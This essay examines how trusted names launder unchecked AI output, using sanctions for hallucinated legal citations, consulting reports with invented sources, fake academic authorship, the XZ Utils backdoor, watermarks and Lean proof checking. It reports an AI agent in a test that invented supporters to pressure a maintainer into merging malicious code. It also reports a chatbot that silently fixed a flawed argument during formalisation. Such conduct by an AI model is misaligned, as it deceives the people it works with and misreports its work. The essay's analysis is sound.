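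Losing work can matter more to a lawyer than the fine. Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer only $250 but also found him unfit to represent the plaintiffs in a class action.

Referrals to disciplinary bodies have an effect only if those bodies act, and some do. The Law Reporters' *Lawyer Faces Fresh Reprimand Over AI ‘Hallucination’ Filings as Fallout Widens* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's Supreme Court reprimanded a former law firm partner in the fourth disciplinary action over the same incident. A court can also suspend lawyers from practising before it. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers for six months in June 2026.

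Judges often reduce penalties for lawyers who admit their mistakes quickly. One Oregon firm avoided sanctions by promptly acknowledging two fake citations. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026), by contrast, describes a Washington State lawyer who did little to correct dozens of errors her opponents had pointed out until the judge ordered her to explain herself. Leniency gives lawyers a reason to correct the record, but it also reduces the penalty they risk by skipping the check and apologising later. The plaintiff's lead lawyer in *Withers* apologised at a hearing in January 2026. In March, before the court had announced her penalty, she filed two more documents containing AI fabrications in a Louisiana court.

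It is hard to tell how well these penalties work. Cases have multiplied while penalties have grown, but AI use has grown too, and there might have been even more cases without the penalties.

### What disclosure and certification add

A rule that makes lawyers disclose AI use gives the judge little information about whether anyone checked the result, because careful lawyers use AI too. The local lawyers in *Withers* could not have disclosed AI use they did not know about, and the Gordon Rees lawyer gave a false answer when the judge asked her directly. A judge could use disclosures to choose which briefs to examine, but that would penalise honest lawyers unless the judge also checked some briefs without disclosures.

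Since 1 June 2026, the rules of New York's state courts have permitted lawyers to use AI without reporting it. Individual judges may also adopt a model provision in the rules that requires lawyers to make sure their filings contain no fabricated cases or other fabricated material.

Some courts have considered also requiring lawyers to certify that a person has checked any AI-generated text. The Fifth Circuit rejected such a rule for all lawyers. The Ninth Circuit required the certification for two years from the firm of the immigration lawyers it suspended. For federal filings, such a certificate largely repeats what the lawyer already certifies under Rule 11, and someone who signs a brief without reading it can sign the certificate just as easily.

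A specific certificate might still help after a fake citation is found, though it would not help anyone find it. A lawyer who signs a statement that they have read every cited case, when they have not, can hardly claim to have been merely careless. This would make a breach of the duty of candour easier to prove, and so could increase the penalty.

### People without lawyers

People representing themselves account for 59% of the American cases in Charlotin's database. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, quoted in Willison (2025), is not surprised that they rely on free or inexpensive AI tools, since most Americans cannot afford a lawyer.

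Rule 11 also applies to litigants who represent themselves, and they sign their own filings. They have no licence to lose, no supervising firm and no future clients, but they can lose money or the case. Even if that risk matters a great deal to them, it does not make them able to check what the AI wrote. They may not know that AI invents cases, may not have access to the databases that lawyers use, and may not understand a decision well enough to tell whether the AI has described it correctly.

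Courts have begun to penalise litigants for false information in AI-drafted filings. In a 2026 child custody case, a New York appeals court held that a party who files such a brief can face sanctions even without a lawyer. *AI sanction cases archive (2025)* describes a judge who declined to give a plaintiff's objections a fresh review because they relied on fictitious cases.

A fine that a large firm would hardly notice could ruin someone who cannot afford a lawyer, and a certificate is of little use to a person who does not know how to do the check. Early warnings and practical help with finding cases would be more likely to improve filings by people without lawyers.

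People without lawyers also have trouble checking the other side's filings. Boies Schiller could check Sullivan & Cromwell's citations, but a tenant or a parent facing a law firm usually can't. In those cases the judge may be the only person able to catch the firm's mistakes, and has the most reason not to rely on its reputation.

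## How unchecked AI work borrows a good name

Sullivan & Cromwell, a famous law firm, filed a motion that contained invented material. A judge who trusted the firm's name would have assumed that somebody had checked the citations. This is reputation laundering, which means presenting unchecked work under a trusted name so that recipients treat it as checked.

Some people attach a good name to unchecked AI work carelessly, and others do it deliberately. Consultants who send out an AI's draft under their firm's name without reading it usually hope it is right, while someone who puts a professor's name on a paper the professor has never seen means to deceive. In both cases the recipient trusts the name instead of checking the work, but the threat of exposure works much better against carelessness, because a careless firm has its own reputation to lose.

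### Consulting reports with invented sources

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the system behind its penalties for jobseekers was working as intended. The department published Deloitte's final report in July 2025, and on 22 August a journalist asked the department about the report's sources.

Letters that DEWR later released include the journalist's list of errors. On six pages, Deloitte had cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. An article attributed to another scholar also appeared to be invented. Deloitte had cited a real article under the wrong title to support a point about software design. That article was about welfare conditions and argued against making them too strict. Fortune (2025) also reports an invented quotation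 from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, had noticed the errors and alerted the media. The department, which had paid for the report and published it, heard about them from the journalist.

DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used it to format citations and summarise a court case, and told Australia's finance department that this had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR complained that Deloitte had never told it this. In an October letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed the appropriate review and oversight processes. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, roughly 22% of a contract worth about A$440,000.

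Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings. That may be true, since a consultant can analyse a computer system properly and still let AI introduce errors into the footnotes. But Deloitte's own chief risk officer directed the review behind that assurance, so unless the department repeated the analysis, it had to trust Deloitte again.

KPMG, another of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms, had similar trouble with an October 2025 report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five of the report's 45 citations were accurate. Another 28 had altered titles or other wrong details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero sells a citation checker and counts a paraphrased title as a possible hallucination, so this tally may overstate the problem. More importantly, of the 33 sources GPTZero could identify,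 12 supported KPMG's claims, 7 partly supported them and 14 did not. KPMG cited a 2019 press release that never mentioned AI as evidence that a Japanese railway used AI agents, and its case study of the telecoms company KPN relied on a source in which the "agents" were people.

*KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) relates that four organisations told the Financial Times that KPMG's report had wrongly described their use of AI. They were the bank UBS, Transport for London, the Swiss national railway and Britain's National Health Service. KPMG withdrew the report. A spokesperson quoted by Going Concern said the firm expects staff to validate AI content and verify sources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed how much of the report AI produced, but readers who assumed that KPMG had verified its case studies were mistaken either way.

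### Bought authorship and stolen names

Someone who buys authorship from a paper mill submits the ready-made paper to a journal or conference. If reviewers accept it, the venue's name makes the purchase look like research, and an employer reading the buyer's CV will assume that the buyer did the work. Research that Anna Abalkina described to Times Higher Education found that paper mills had advertised many papers that were later submitted to scientific conferences.

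A journal can also publish an article under a researcher's name without permission. In December 2023, the *Global International Journal of Innovative Research* published an article on business strategy under the name of Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering in Athens. Spinellis had not written it. According to *Identity Theft in Academia* (Dominy, 2026), he found out nine months later, when a colleague asked for a newsletter item about it.

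Spinellis (2025), in *False authorship*, downloaded all 220 of the journal's articles and examined the 53 with the fewest in-text citations. At least 48 appeared to be AI-generated. Spinellis had picked those 53 as the most suspicious, so the result is weak evidence about the rest. Several of the examined articles carried the names of professors at well-known universities, at least two of whom had died years earlier. Many gave a wrong email address, probably to keep readers from contacting the supposed authors.

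The journal's first five articles all had false authors, and Spinellis found no false authors after the 52nd article. This pattern suggests that the journal used the names of famous universities to look respectable until enough real authors were willing to pay its $500 fee. It may also have sold authorship. One author told Spinellis that the editors appeared to publish ready-made articles and then invite people to put their names to them.

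False attribution predates chatbots. Inside Higher Ed describes how leading scientists found crude, probably machine-written articles under their names in journals published by Prime Scholars. AI has made such articles longer and easier to produce. Spinellis got a 1,900-word article from ChatGPT with 67 words of instructions.

NBC News' *Academic journals publishing fake AI generated stories* (2026) describes a network of fake journals that published more than a hundred AI-generated papers within a few months. One appeared under the name of Vasant Dhar, a New York University professor, and was listed among Dhar's publications on Google Scholar. In November, Asaf's *‘AI Slop’ Papers Published Under Prominent Academics’ Names* (2026) reported on another group of little-known journals doing the same thing. *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet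 机器之心, names Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, three of the best-known researchers in AI, among the papers' supposed authors.

That investigation began when Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, got an automatic alert about a new paper under his name. Said complained to the company that had registered the journal's web address. The company replied that the article was gone, but the journal had kept it and replaced Said's name with someone else's. Two days later, the journal changed the name again.

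Established journals can be fooled too. The Scientist's *Impersonation Scandals Shake Academic Publishing* reports that Mohamed Shaaban, an electrical engineer in Taiwan, learned of a paper in *Results in Engineering* only when the journal wrote to his university address, which the submitter had not used. Requiring an address from a real university would not stop every fake, since an analysis of accounts set up for AI conferences found 94 fake profiles that had passed this kind of check.

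The people whose names are taken bear much of the documented harm, because they have to find the papers, disown them and persuade someone to remove them. Retraction Watch's *Journal goes dark after impersonating Eric Topol and others* mentions a publisher that demanded $500 from Laertis Ikonomou, an associate professor at the University at Buffalo, to retract a commentary Ikonomou had never seen. Asaf's article also raises the worry that the famous names could tempt doctoral students to submit their own work to such journals, but this is so far only a prediction.

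### Building a record in order to spend it

Some deceivers earn trust by doing real work first. One volunteer had long maintained XZ Utils, a data-compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system. In 2021, an account whose owner nobody had met began contributing useful changes. 404 Media's *Bullying in Open Source Software Is a Massive Security Vulnerability* recounts that the attacker also pressured the maintainer to share control, and eventually became a trusted maintainer. In February 2024, the attacker released a version containing a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that used the software.

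Everyone who installed that version inferred from two years of sound work that the next release was sound too. That inference is normally a good one, but it failed here because the attacker valued the record only for the access it gave. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks after the first affected release, while investigating why logins on a test machine had become slightly slow. ITPro's *Fears over copycat XZ-style attacks mount as open source devs targeted* notes that the backdoor had not spread very far by then, and that other projects later reported being approached in similar ways.

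The threat of a lost reputation does not deter such a person. Someone who builds a record only to misuse it will consider the effort worthwhile if

$$s \times G > B$$

where *s* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *G* is the gain from it and *B* is the cost of building the record. Suppose the gain is worth 100 and the chance of success is 10%. If the record takes two years of skilled work that costs 30, the attack is not worth preparing. If AI agents can earn the same record for 3, it is, and the attacker can afford to lose the account and start another. A maintainer who examines only newcomers' changes would never find out in time.

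People were already building reputations with little effort before AI agents could write much software. *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs* (Gooding, 2024) describes accounts that attached themselves to finished discussions and code changes on GitHub to appear more active than they were. An AI agent could go further by writing fixes that deserve to be accepted. Its record would accurately show that it can write good code, but would not show what its operator wants.

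*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the clearest case so far of an AI agent using deception to gain trust. During a test in July 2026, the agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had given it internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the incident does not show how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

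That agent used false supporters instead of a long record, and it failed within days. An agent that slowly earned maintainers' trust before attacking would be harder to stop. The XZ attack shows that a human can do this. It is reasonable to predict that AI agents will do it at scale, but no known attack of this kind has yet used a reputation built by AI.

### How one check comes to look like several

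People can also rely on a name or a stamp of approval more widely than anyone intended. A journal accepts a paper, a search engine lists it, other researchers cite it, and a reader who sees it for the fifth time assumes that several people have examined it. If a competent check misses 30% of bad papers, five independent checks would miss only about 0.2% of them. But if only the journal checks and four others rely on its result, 30% get through, and if the journal didn't check either, all of them do.

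Google Scholar listed articles from the journal that used Spinellis's name, and other authors cited at least eight of them. One AI-generated article with a false author is now cited in conference proceedings from Springer Nature, a major publisher. Nobody outside the journal need have acted dishonestly. Google does not promise to check what Google Scholar lists, and the citing authors may have taken the listing as a sign of quality.

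KPMG's report spread in a similar way, with a much stronger reputation behind it. Trade publications and a large Czech newspaper covered it, and some repeated its claim that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. KPMG's own survey of chief executives from the same month put the figure at 71%, though the two numbers may come from different questions. GPTZero also got ChatGPT and Gemini to cite the report. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* quotes GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, who calls such repeated errors "secondary hallucinations". Someone who sees the same claim in a trade magazine and a chatbot's answer may think two independent sources agree, when both got it from KPMG.

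Citations can also be taken as a sign of quality. The Scientist reports on plagiarised preprints, attributed to people who do not exist, that seem designed to raise somebody's citation count. A university that counts citations would treat each citation as a sign that another researcher found the work useful. A researcher noticed the scheme because one preprint's references had nothing to do with its subject. The people who gained the most citations deny any involvement and say they reported the papers themselves. They may be telling the truth, since anyone can cite a person without permission.

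Even a server that disclaims quality control can give authors status. Reese Richardson told Times Higher Education that in some fields, having a complete paper on arXiv is now an accomplishment in its own right. An employer impressed by the listing is assuming that arXiv's moderators checked the work in a way they never offered to.

Ma calls the accumulated result "epistemic pollution", a term that covers careless work as well as fraud, in both mainstream and predatory journals. The best-measured example is invented references that survive from preprints into published papers. People usually discover them when they try to use one. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a librarian at an English hospital whose colleague could not find two references from a Springer Nature journal. The librarian checked the issues where the articles should have been and found different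 articles there.

### Why careful colleagues pay for careless ones

If some people at a firm forward AI output without reading it, a recipient who finds out usually cannot tell which people do this. The recipient can then trust everyone at the firm a little less or start checking everyone's work.

The maintainer's decision rule gives a sense of how many careless colleagues it takes. As before, a sound piece of work is worth 10, a bad one costs 20, and checking costs 3. Suppose 95% of the work from careful staff is sound, but only half of the work from careless staff is. If *s* is the share of work that comes from careless staff, the chance that a piece from the firm is sound is

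$$p = 0.95 - 0.45s$$

The recipient should accept work unread only while *p* is above 0.85, so once careless staff produce more than about 22% of the work, they should check all of it. Each check on a careful employee's work then costs 3 and prevents an average loss of only 1. If the recipient is so busy that a check costs 7, checking is never worthwhile, and they should accept everything until the careless share reaches about 63%, then reject everything, including the 37% that careful staff produced.

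arXiv reacted in this way when it stopped accepting a university address as enough for a first-time submitter. Its decision affected careful doctoral students along with the people who had sent in rubbish.

Distrust can also spread further than legal responsibility. Deloitte's letter to DEWR states that each of its member firms is a separate legal entity, liable only for its own acts. But when another Deloitte report, for a Canadian provincial government, turned out to contain apparently AI-generated citations, Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, counted it as the firm's second such controversy that year. This is fair, because the member firms share a name that makes clients trust them all more, and they cannot expect clients to ignore the connection when something goes wrong.

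Some people lose trust because of a group they never belonged to. In April 2026, the cardiologist Eric Topol warned more than a million followers about a paper that a fake journal had published under his name. Dominy reports that the journal had listed real academics as editors without their knowledge, and that people publicly accused them of taking part. One of the academics, Zarnie Khadjesari, a professor at the University of East Anglia, had to defend herself on social media.

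How much trust a firm should lose over one bad report depends on how someone found it. Suppose 2% of one firm's reports contain invented sources and 20% of another's do. If a client picks one report at random and finds invented sources, the report is ten times as likely to have come from the second kind of firm. But if an investigator searches 500 reports from each firm for a bad one, they will almost certainly find one at both. GPTZero found KPMG's report with an automated search for suspicious citations. Raconteur reports that in another investigation, GPTZero found that 16 of the 27 citations in an EY Canada report were to nonexistent sources. These findings show that bad reports got past both firms' controls, but a client can't learn from them how often this happens or which firm is worse.

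By mid-2026, three of the Big Four had faced such accusations. eMarketer's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms* is commentary and doesn't measure clients' trust. Other German carmakers lost sales after Volkswagen's scandal, which makes wider damage plausible for consulting firms too. But the documented harm in consulting is limited to a partial refund, withdrawn or corrected reports, and false claims that others repeated. A lasting drop in the value clients place on all the firms' work is still a prediction. Researchers could test it by comparing how fees and contracts changed after each exposure at the accused firms and at similar firms that had not been accused.

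### Whether exposure keeps reputations accurate

A more hopeful reading of these scandals is that they show the system working, since a reputation is useful only if it falls when the work gets worse. Any clients who believed that Deloitte's reviewers checked every source were wrong, and Rudge's discovery made their opinion of the firm more accurate. The refund and the public apology also gave other firms a reason to check.

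Its success depends partly on how quickly errors come to light. The table shows the four cases with reasonably clear dates.

| Case | When the work appeared | When someone noticed | Delay | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's Australian report | July 2025 | August 2025 | About 7 weeks | A specialist in welfare law |
| KPMG's report on AI agents | October 2025 | June 2026 | About 7½ months | A company that sells a citation checker |
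| Article under Spinellis's name | December 2023 | September 2024 | About 9 months | A colleague |
| XZ Utils backdoor | February 2024 | March 2024 | About 5 weeks | An engineer investigating slow logins |

Five to seven weeks is quick compared with academic corrections. But the delay for XZ Utils excludes the two years of good work that raised the reputation of the attacker's account and made the eventual attack easier. Nine months is long enough for other authors to cite a paper, and KPMG's claims had reached newspapers and chatbots before anyone withdrew them.

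The true delays are probably longer on average, because the table can include only work that somebody caught. A report with subtler errors, or one that no specialist happened to read, may still be in use. None of the four discoveries came from a routine check by the recipient. Rudge knew the legal literature, Spinellis's colleague knew Spinellis, and Freund was looking into something else. A firm can't count on such people happening to notice errors to keep its reputation accurate.

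Exposure may also be slow to change other firms' habits. KPMG published its report on 28 October 2025, two weeks after Deloitte Australia's chief executive apologised for much the same failure. KPMG's staff may have finished writing before the news broke, but they still had time to look up 45 citations. One case cannot show that exposure has no effect, since nobody hears about the reports that firms corrected before publication.

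Exposure does much less against deliberate fraud, because the loss falls on the person whose name was used, and the people who used it can move on to another. Topol's fake journal vanished within hours of the warning, along with its publisher, but its owners could presumably set up another. The journal that had used Spinellis's name went offline for a time and came back with only that one article removed. Its publisher ran ten other titles. Said's complaint only led the journal to put another person's name on the same paper.

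## What provenance records and machine-checkable evidence can replace

Somebody submitted a paper to *Results in Engineering* under the name of Mohamed Shaaban, who knew nothing about it. A proper identity check could have stopped it. The same check would not have stopped KPMG's report on AI agents, because KPMG really did publish it. Evidence that AI wrote either text would have been little help in judging whether the text was sound, since AI also writes plenty of sound work.

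A recipient may want to know who vouches for a piece of work, how it was produced, and whether it is right. Recipients who rely on reputation guess whether the work is right from who vouches for it. Signatures, watermarks and proof checkers can replace parts of that guess with evidence, as long as recipients don't assume the work is right just because they have verified who sent it.

### What a valid signature establishes

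A digital signature uses two linked keys, a secret key that only the signer holds and a public key that anyone can have. Software uses the secret key to compute the signature from the contents of a file. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the contents, and changing a single character of the file makes the check fail.

The best-known signed record for media files is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program attaches a list of statements to the file, such as which device recorded it, how it was edited and whether AI generated any of it. It also adds a digital fingerprint of the contents and signs the package with a key that a certificate links to a company or device. A recipient's software can confirm that the certificate's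 holder signed these statements and that nobody has altered the file since.

Software that checks a provenance record cannot confirm that the record's statements are true. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. Even without such a flaw, a research group can sign a genuine microscope image and then describe it as showing the wrong cells.

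These records are also easy to lose. Taking a screenshot or copying text from a signed PDF into a submission form drops the record, and many websites delete it when they process an upload. In October 2025, the Washington Post posted an AI-generated video with Content Credentials on eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was artificial. Until most files from honest people arrive with their records intact, a missing record is hardly evidence of anything.

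Git, which most software projects use to track changes, lets programmers sign each commit (a recorded change to the code) with a key. GitHub marks the commit as verified if the key belongs to the programmer's account. This helps because Git otherwise lets anyone put a known programmer's name on a change. But anyone who steals the key gets the same mark, and so does an AI agent that the programmer allows to use it. The XZ Utils releases with the backdoor also had valid signatures, because the attacker signed them with their own key.

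In 2025, STM, the trade association for academic publishers, published a framework for matching the strength of a journal's checks on authors' identities to the risk. A journal might accept a login through the author's university, or an ORCID record that an employer has added to. ORCID gives each researcher a permanent number to distinguish them from others with the same name. Anyone can register, and researchers fill in much of their own record, so the number alone shows little. An entry that a university has added is better evidence because the university has confirmed it.

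These checks make impersonation harder, although stolen accounts and some fake profiles still pass them. They also make penalties more effective. In the earlier formula, a submitter checks AI output only if the expected reputational loss exceeds the cost of checking. That assumes the loss falls on the right person. Let *a* be the chance that it does:

$$e \times d \times a \times R > k$$

Suppose a piece of work has a 0.3 chance of containing an error, an error has a 0.2 chance of being detected, and the person blamed for it loses 50. The expected loss from not checking is then 3 if the blame always reaches the person responsible and 1.5 if it reaches them half the time. If checking costs 2, it is worthwhile only in the first case. A verified identity can therefore make work more reliable without anyone learning whether a particular piece is correct, as long as somebody is still looking for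 errors.

### How a text watermark works

A watermark carries information about how somebody produced a text. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described a widely studied method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each choice, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and then nudges the model towards green. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can repeat the divisions and count the green tokens. In ordinary text of *T* tokens, about half are green by chance. If the actual count is *g*, the evidence for a watermark is

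$$z=\frac{g-T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

If 140 of 200 tokens are green, the score is about 5.7, which chance would produce less than once in 100 million passages. If someone rewords the passage until only 112 are green, the score falls to 1.7, which chance produces about once in 22 passages, too often for any journal to accuse an author on that basis.

Watermarks are harder to remove from longer texts. In later tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, people paraphrased watermarked passages, and a detector needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise them when its threshold allowed one false alarm in 100,000. A detector might still recognise a paraphrased paper, but probably not a paraphrased abstract or cover letter. Watermarking also works poorly where there is little choice of wording, as in quotations and much computer code. The people running the model also have to switch it on, and someone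 with their own copy of an open model can leave it off.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that computers can detect. This duty began to apply in August 2026, with a grace period for systems already on the market, and does not cover AI that only helps with standard editing. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must also disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A consulting firm could therefore publish an AI-written report without a label if a member of staff had reviewed it. Its readers would have to rely on the firm's reputation for the quality of that review, as KPMG's readers did.

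Little is known about how well such rules work. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records on AI in research and peer review. They found plenty of evidence that venues had introduced detectors and disclosure rules, but much less about how authors adapted afterwards. They caution that a detector's benchmark score does not show that it deters anyone.

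### Why people have a reason to hide their use of AI

When no watermark survives, recipients depend on submitters to disclose their use of AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on how such disclosure affects trust. Participants consistently placed less trust in supervisors, professors, analysts, artists, investment funds and others who disclosed using AI. It made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and rewording it did not remove the effect. People lost even more trust when someone else exposed their AI use.

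The experiments measured trust, and an editor might still accept a paper from someone they trust slightly less. But the results suggest why voluntary labels would be incomplete. Suppose submitters lose 2 units of trust if they disclose AI use and 5 if they hide it and are exposed. They lose less on average by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above 40%, and those who paraphrase can keep it well below that.

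Labels become misleading when many AI users don't disclose. If 60 of 100 submitters use AI and only 15 of them disclose it, 45 of the 85 unlabelled submissions, more than half, also involve AI. A recipient who checks only the labelled work would miss most AI-assisted submissions and discourage the 15 who disclosed from doing so again.

Disclosures of AI use become less reliable when careers depend on them. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) expects researchers to word their disclosures carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once hiring committees use them to judge candidates. He also recommends guidelines from a group of theoretical computer scientists, which advise committees to consider at most three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onwards and to test how well the candidate understands them, for instance at a blackboard. This takes far longer than reading a disclosure, but candidates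 can't pass the test by wording a disclosure carefully.

A disclosure can still be useful if it covers the checking as well as the writing. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for a classic network problem. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that AI generated the main ideas and that they carefully verified the work before simplifying the presentation. A reader learns from this that three people whose reputations depend on the paper claim to have checked it, but still has to take their word for it.

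### What a proof checker settled about VP ≠ VNP

A formal proof removes the need to take anyone's word that the reasoning is correct. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. Its kernel, a comparatively small program, checks whether every step follows from the ones before it, regardless of who sent the proof.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It concerns two similar calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the rows are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For large tables, both have an enormous number of terms, but mathematicians know a shortcut for the determinant. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and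 multiplications.

By Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations needed for an *n* × *n* table is at least

$$2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$$

The Ω means "at least some constant times this, for large *n*". An efficient method would need at most about *n* to some fixed power *k*, or 2 to the power *k* log *n*. Since (log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup> eventually outgrows *k* log *n* for every *k*, no efficient method exists. OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, which also rules out an efficient method.

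Under older standards, a recipient would have found these papers very hard to accept. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) describes Anthropic's paper as 70 pages long, with Claude and the company as authors and no human author. Anthropic's paper came with 73,000 lines of Lean code, and OpenAI's came with 440,000. About two days after the release, 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026) reported that no mathematician had yet checked all of Anthropic's proof by hand.

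Aaronson nevertheless considers both results certified to a much higher standard than journals normally demand. Journal referees read a proof once, may skip routine steps and seldom work through every line. Lean checks every line, and a sceptic or a rival company can rerun the check. Readers therefore don't need to rely on Anthropic's or OpenAI's reputation to establish that the code proves the theorem written in it.

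### What people still have to read

A person still has to confirm that the machine-checked theorem is the one the paper announces. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates the danger with Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* never equals *c<sup>n</sup>* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number of at least 3. A short Lean version that looks right uses the natural numbers for *a*, *b* and *c*, and in Lean these include 0. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

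That slip is harmless because nobody could prove the resulting false statement. A slip that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. In VP ≠ VNP, for instance, a calculation may reuse its intermediate results. If a definition accidentally forbade this, Lean could accept a correct proof that the permanent is hard under the stricter rule, which would be a weaker theorem. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers such mismatches a bigger problem than bugs in Lean.

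The amount to read varies widely. Some statements take a few lines because Mathlib, Lean's main library, already has the definitions and experts have vetted them. But Xena mentions that formally stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, took more than 10,000 lines of new code. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial AI-written definitions, and Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have checked them carefully.

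Sometimes a paper's formal code proves something other than its main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a busy reader could easily miss the mismatch because the existence of Lean code is reassuring. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, presumed that OpenAI's solution to a problem he had worked on for years was correct, partly because there was "supposedly a Lean formalization". This was a reasonable first guess, and Yuen intended to study the proof. But readers who stop there are taking the label "checked in Lean" on trust, as they might an institution's name.

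Mathematicians have shown how to verify a proof without relying on the reputation of whoever released it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers checked it over the following day. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem it proved was identical to the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Finally, the volunteers ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages, in case Lean itself had a flaw.

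Lean had a bug earlier in 2026 that could have let through a false proof. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann hypothesis proof come with formal proofs that they can never accept a false proof, if standard set theory is consistent. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) kept a public log as the tests finished, reporting that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled and that an independent checker accepted the full proof in under half an hour.

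The volunteers didn't have to trust Alpöge, but an unknown author might have struggled to attract them. Checking a proof can also take more computing power than a reviewer has. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician behind Xena ran out of memory trying to compile it. He refused to vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic lent him a 96-core machine. Reputation doesn't affect whether a checker accepts such a proof, but it may affect who gets help running the checker.

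A correct theorem can also come with an incorrect explanation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a bad argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the true value is 1. When they asked the chatbot to turn the argument into Lean, it corrected the factorisation without pointing out the error and returned a valid proof of the same statement, so the Lean code did not verify the argument they had given it.

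Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One estimate in the paper needs bounds on four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. They claim that Lean has not verified the proof as written, not that the proof is wrong. Aaronson is impatient with people who reject a result over small deviations like this, and he is right that they don't affect the theorem. But they matter to someone who wants to use an intermediate step from the paper, because Lean may have checked a different step.

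### A correct proof with a disputed origin

The Navier–Stokes result also shows that a proof checker can do little to settle a dispute over credit. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had proved that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI, as quoted by Willison, said the agents took about 88 hours and the Lean version of the proof took another 17. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean all but guarantees that the proof is correct.

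Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* describes a dispute between OpenAI and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who wanted to know how the company had reached its result so quickly. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used smooth forcing to prove blowup for the simpler Euler equations by 15 August. OpenAI began its own work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later realised was related to them. Buckmaster had also been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and asked whether the company's model had trained on or had access to them. He says he got no answer about training.

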